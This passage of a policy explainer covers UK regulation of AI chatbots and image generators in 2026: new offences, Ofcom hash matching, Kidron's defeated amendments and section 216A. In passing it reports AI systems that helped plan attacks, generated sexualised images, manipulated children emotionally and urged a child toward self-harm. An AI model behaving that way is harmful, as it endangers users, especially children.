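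It was already illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM, but not to possess a model specially adapted to produce it. The offence on child abuse generators fills this gap. It covers a thing "made or adapted" for this purpose, which suggests that it targets specialised models more than general image generators that people misuse. The Act also extends the ban on so-called paedophile manuals so that it treats AI-generated material in the same way as real material. A separate offence covers people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse.

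The offence on intimate image generators addresses the harm caused by nudification sites much more directly than section 81 does. A company such as Itai Tech could not avoid liability by checking its customers' ages, because supplying the tool would itself be the crime. But prosecuting a company based abroad may be difficult, and it is less clear whether the offence would apply to a general chatbot such as Grok when its safeguards fail.

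The Crime and Policing Act also makes creating and requesting purported intimate images of adults priority offences under the Online Safety Act. User-to-user services have to manage the risk of people using them to commit priority offences, as well as the risk of people seeing the results. X might therefore have to reduce the chance that someone uses Grok on X to make a fake nude, even if the person never posts it. A standalone generator without search or sharing would still have no such duty, because the change adds offences but doesn't extend the Act to new types of service, which ministers gained a separate power to do.

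Under the 2026 Act, a user-to-user service must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a report about it under the new rules, and a search service must make sure that people can no longer find it through its results. A company commits a crime if it fails to comply with a final Ofcom decision requiring it to deal with intimate images. Ministers can also appoint trusted flaggers, who would report images and help services decide which ones qualify. Ministers can set up a register of intimate images that services would have to remove and keep off their sites, with penalties of up to £3 million for failing to comply.

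The sharing, threatening, creating and requesting offences are in force. It is less certain whether the newer provisions are, because parts of an Act often start later than Royal Assent, and Osborne Clarke's June briefing gives no start date for the generator offences or the 48-hour duty. In September Ofcom said it would consult by the end of the year on changing its codes to reflect the 48-hour duty.

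### Finding images before people report them

A takedown rule depends on someone noticing the image and reporting it. In its 2026 changes to its codes of practice, Ofcom asks services to look for illegal images themselves using hash matching. This technique turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, which a service can compare with those of known illegal images. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), published on 18 May, recommended hash matching for intimate images on certain sites and apps, as Ofcom had already done for CSAM.

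The new measure came into force on 30 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) warned that companies without hash matching would have to prove that they had an equally effective alternative. Ofcom continued to recommend the database of StopNCII.org, which the charity SWGfL runs. People can use the service to make a hash of an intimate image, including a deepfake, on their own phone or computer, so they send only the hash and not the image. SWGfL's research suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year.

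Alongside the warning, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme focused on pornography and instant messaging services. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were introducing StopNCII's system and several others had blocked access from the UK, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). On 26 October it also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it chose not to name because of the nature of the sites. Ofcom is examining whether these services prevent intimate image abuse and remove it quickly, so the investigations concern the people in the images, unlike the Itai Tech case.

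Hash matching detects only images that are already in the database, so it is weak against newly generated AI images. The person depicted may not know the image exists. Hash matching can slow the spread of a deepfake after someone has found it and added its hash, but it will usually miss the first upload.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026 with its final decisions, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) nobody has previously identified. This is the measure best suited to AI-generated material, although it also covers photographs of real abuse. Ofcom is also extending hash matching for CSAM to more services, including user-to-user pornography sites, and recommending that services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

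These measures still have to go through Parliament before Ofcom can enforce them. They don't include an equivalent recommendation for detecting new intimate images of adults, but Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that could detect a wider range of harms.

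## What has Parliament done about the AI services the Act misses?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, investigated how false claims spread online around the riots of summer 2024. Its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, recommended legislation requiring generative AI companies to give Ofcom risk assessments, explain their safeguards, let users complain about outputs, and protect children from harmful ones. Social networks already had similar duties.

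The government refused that autumn, saying that the Act already covered AI-generated content and that further legislation would delay the existing duties. Ofcom had told the same inquiry that the Act did not fully cover chatbots. Both statements could be true, because the government was talking about content and Ofcom about services. A platform has duties over AI text that someone posts there, but the company behind a standalone chatbot has none over the same text in a private reply. The committee had asked about the companies, so the government's answer did not address its point.

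Ministers were still giving incomplete answers in November. On the 4th, a minister told the Lords that the Act placed "robust duties on all in-scope services, including those deploying chatbots", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Safeguarding* (2025). On the 24th, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra correctly said that sharing and web search features bring a chatbot under the Act, but did not say that other chatbots were mostly unregulated.

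Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, changed the government's position in evidence to the committee on 3 December 2025. She said she was worried about chatbots' effects on children and that the government would legislate if necessary. She had asked officials to review how the Act covered chatbots and promised to fill any gaps. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later confirmed this in an answer on Parallel Parliament. In January 2026 the Grok affair made the question urgent. On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the gap so that every chatbot provider would have to deal with illegal content.

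Two weeks later the government put its new view in writing. It told Lord Davies, the Conservative spokesman in the Lords, that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

### Two remedies in one Bill

On 2 March the government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large criminal justice bill that had nearly finished its passage through the Lords. The amendment would let the Secretary of State extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services by regulations. Baroness Kidron, who had tried and failed to bring machine-generated content into the Act in 2023, wanted the Bill itself to create criminal offences.

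One of her proposals, Amendment 422D, would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produced tactics for terrorism or other violence, threatened national security, or encouraged activity that endangered the public. A company would also have committed an offence by supplying a chatbot without assessing it for these risks, or by releasing one without acting on a risk it had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said the amendments as a whole would also outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable.

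In a speech on 18 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Kidron argued that families had nowhere to seek help when a chatbot harmed a child. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police have no perpetrator to pursue because they do not treat a chatbot as a person. Two weeks earlier, Megan Garcia had come to Parliament to talk about her son Sewell Setzer, the American teenager who died after a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. That service had since closed to under-18s, but Kidron said many others had no such limit. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks in the United States, including on a school and a synagogue.

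She thought the government's amendment was worded too broadly and was too vague about what would follow. It did not define a chatbot, and it covered only illegal content, so it left out coercion and emotional manipulation. Officials had told her they meant to narrow the scope later and could not guarantee that the final rules would include generative AI or search.

Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister, replied that the government shared Kidron's aim but wanted time to consult and get the rules right. He had a good point about workability, because Kidron's main offence did not mention intent and gave no defence to a company that had taken reasonable care. Unless a court read in some mental element, one dangerous answer from a well-tested assistant could have made its supplier a criminal, even if the user had worked hard to get round the safeguards. The definition of a chatbot was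 also wide enough to cover nearly every general assistant. The offence of supplying an unassessed chatbot was easier to justify, because a company could comply by doing the assessment.

The Lords approved a set of Kidron's amendments that day, as the law firm RPC reported in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The Bill went back to the Commons with both remedies in it.

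### What became of the Kidron amendments?

The amendments did not become law. By the time the Lords finished with the Bill on 25 March, they had made 532 changes, 27 of them against the government's wishes (House of Commons Library, 2026). The Commons considered the changes on 14 April and rejected Kidron's amendments. The government instead proposed a duty to report to Parliament by the end of the year on its progress with regulations.

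Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments on 16 April. She complained of "process, not action", and said ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling their alternative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Hanson replied that the two sides disagreed only about what would be most effective and enforceable, and that the government's approach kept chatbots within the Online Safety Act's scheme.

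She lost by 115 votes to 121. The division list in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that 117 of the 121 peers who voted against her were Labour. Conservatives and Liberal Democrats cast 83 of the votes on her side, and only one Labour peer voted with her. The Lords therefore gave way, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April with the government's power and the reporting duty included.

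The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains no general offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot, though some legal commentary gives a different impression. RPC's article was written while the amendments were still before Parliament. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new criminal offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate prohibited content, but the vote of 16 April shows that this is wrong about the offences Kidron proposed. The confusion may come from the Act's separate offences on tools for generating child abuse images and fake intimate images.

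### How section 216A works

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* puts the government's power into the Online Safety Act as section 216A. It came into force at Royal Assent but places no duties on any company until ministers make regulations.

The power applies to any "AI service", which means an internet service that can generate AI content, even if only a little of its content comes from AI. This includes standalone chatbots, companion apps, image generators and perhaps a shop's customer service bot. It does not include a model that someone runs offline. Regulations may cover some kinds of service and exempt others, or set thresholds such as those for the largest platforms. They may apply to overseas companies if the service has a link with the UK.

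Ministers can use the power only to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Within those limits, regulations can give AI companies the same duties that user-to-user and search services already have, including risk assessment, prevention, removal and complaints. They can also require companies to report AI-generated child abuse material and deal with fraudulent advertisements. They could give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information, write codes and impose fines. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, expects the power to bring many more chatbots under the Act.

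Ministers could require a nudification site to stop adults from creating fake intimate images, as well as check its visitors' ages. Regulations could also require a standalone chatbot's company to assess whether people might use it to plan a bombing or write fraudulent emails, and to act on what it found.

Regulations may also change the parts of the Act that mention bots and automated tools, including one in the definition of illegal content. This may be necessary because many crimes depend on what a person intended. Peers asked in 2023 whose intent would count when a machine wrote the words, and ministers left that to be inferred from the circumstances. Ministers will need a better answer if they want Ofcom to judge a reply that no person wrote or chose to send.

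Before ministers can make the regulations, they must lay a draft before Parliament, and both Houses must approve it. MPs and peers can debate and reject the draft but cannot amend it.

### The Henry VIII objection

Section 216A lets ministers make regulations amending "any provision" of the Online Safety Act for the purposes the section permits. A power to change an Act of Parliament by regulations is known as a Henry VIII power, after the king whose proclamations had the force of law. Kidron said this one gave one person in one department "absolute power to change absolutely everything" that Parliament had spent years debating.

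That was an overstatement, because ministers cannot use the power to regulate lawful content for its own sake or to change the Act's definition of harm. A regulation that only weakened the Act would be hard to connect with reducing risk, and someone could challenge it in court. Kidron also told peers that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations, but Parliament has to approve them.

Parliament's approval is a weak check, however. It very rarely rejects regulations, partly because it would lose the useful parts along with the bad ones. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the Lords committee that examines such legislation, said in the March debate that the quality of much of it was "lamentable". Departments often sent it without a proper explanation or any assessment of its impact, according to Parallel Parliament. The weak check matters more than usual here because the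 most contested questions are all left to the regulations: which chatbots to include, which to exempt and what their providers must do.

The government defended the power mainly on the grounds of speed. In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office, Ministry of Justice and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that AI services were changing quickly and that ministers wanted to act once they had consulted, without waiting for another suitable bill. The departments acknowledged the "Henry VIII nature" of the power. They said they could not put detailed duties in the Bill because they did not yet have evidence on which measures would work. They also thought the power was predictable, since the new duties would resemble existing ones.

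Regulations can be quicker than an Act. The Online Safety Act took four and a half years from white paper to Royal Assent. But section 216A does not oblige ministers to use their power to make regulations. They must report by 31 December 2026 only if they have not laid draft regulations before then, and a report of little progress would meet that duty. The claim that another bill might be a long time coming also looks weaker now, because in September the government promised new primary legislation on protecting children from nude images, which could in principle include duties for chatbots too.

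Parliament could have reduced the problem by writing the basic duties into the Act and leaving only the details to regulations. For example, it could have required every large chatbot provider to assess the risk of illegal content. That duty hardly needed a long consultation, because search engines and social networks already had it.

### Harms that are not crimes

Much of what worried Kidron is lawful, and section 216A lets ministers apply only the Act's illegal content duties to AI services, not its duties to protect children from harmful but legal content. Regulations under the section could deal with a chatbot that encouraged someone to take their own life, because that is a crime, but not with a companion app that tells a lonely 14-year-old it loves them or pleads with them not to log off, or a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old how to hide an eating disorder.

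The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which also became law in April, gives ministers a different power for this. They can restrict children's use of online services and features, whether or not any content is illegal. Under *Online safety etc*, the relevant part of that Act, the Secretary of State "must" use the power after a national consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, and must have regard to the responses. This duty is firmer than any in section 216A, though the minister still decides which measures are appropriate. Ofcom must provide research and advice on request. Ministers can also set the age, anywhere between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services using their personal data, as Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains.

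The consultation opened on 2 March, the day the government tabled its chatbot amendment, and closed in May. On 15 June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced a ban on social media for under-16s. The wider package included a plan to stop under-18s from using sexualised chatbots. If the plan covers written conversations, it will fill a gap left by Part 5, which does not require an age check for text-only pornography.

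In July ministers added plans to require breaks in children's chatbot use and to act on dangerous mental health advice. The first measure deals with chatbot design and the second with lawful replies. A break might interrupt the long sessions that make a companion hard to leave, although a teenager could move to another app. Bad mental health advice is harder to regulate, because a company has to stop the harmful answers without making its chatbot refuse to talk to a child in trouble.

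The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives the government's timetable for the package. Ministers would lay the first regulations by the end of the year, and the changes would take effect in spring 2027.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Responsibility has moved since Kendall gave her evidence, and Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, now speaks for the government on online safety. On 8 September, when she announced the planned legislation on nude images, she told MPs to expect the government to act "more quickly and more decisively", according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Narayan remains Minister for AI, but a letter to him in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) places him in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Chatbot regulation therefore involves ministers in different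 departments.

The government does not appear to have published any draft regulations under section 216A by early December, seven months after it gained the power to make them. In an undated exchange on Westminster Brief, a minister cited this power in response to MPs' concerns about AI safety. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

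The children's measures have moved faster. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) announced regulations, to be laid before Parliament on 8 December, that would raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 starting on 26 May 2027. They apply to platforms where users can view other users' content and that have an endless feed or certain other features that keep people engaged. A standalone chatbot does not meet that description because it does not show other users' content. By May the government also plans to lay regulations on livestreaming, contact with strangers, overnight curfews and the use of social media without an account, but that list does not include the chatbot measures.

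Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that children were more likely to use chatbots than adults, about two-thirds of whom did. Both groups were turning to them for companionship. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same day. The figures cover chatbots in general, so they do not show how many children use a service that the Act misses. But they suggest that a rule for companion apps alone would leave out many of the chatbots children use.

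Parliamentary committees have begun to ask for more than an extension of the Online Safety Act. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI law and a single AI regulator. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also wanted people to be able to get redress when something goes wrong, which Kidron had found missing from the government's plan. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's controls on AI, including safety evidence before release and the power to stop a dangerous system.

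On 27 November, 52 MPs and peers asked the government to take AI chatbot toys off sale until someone had shown them to be safe. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that one toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. A toy that talks to one child and answers only from its model is a standalone chatbot, so the Online Safety Act gives its maker no duties. Regulations under section 216A could require the maker to assess the risk of illegal replies. But ministers would model those regulations on existing duties, which let a company assess its own product and do not require Ofcom's approval before it goes on sale.
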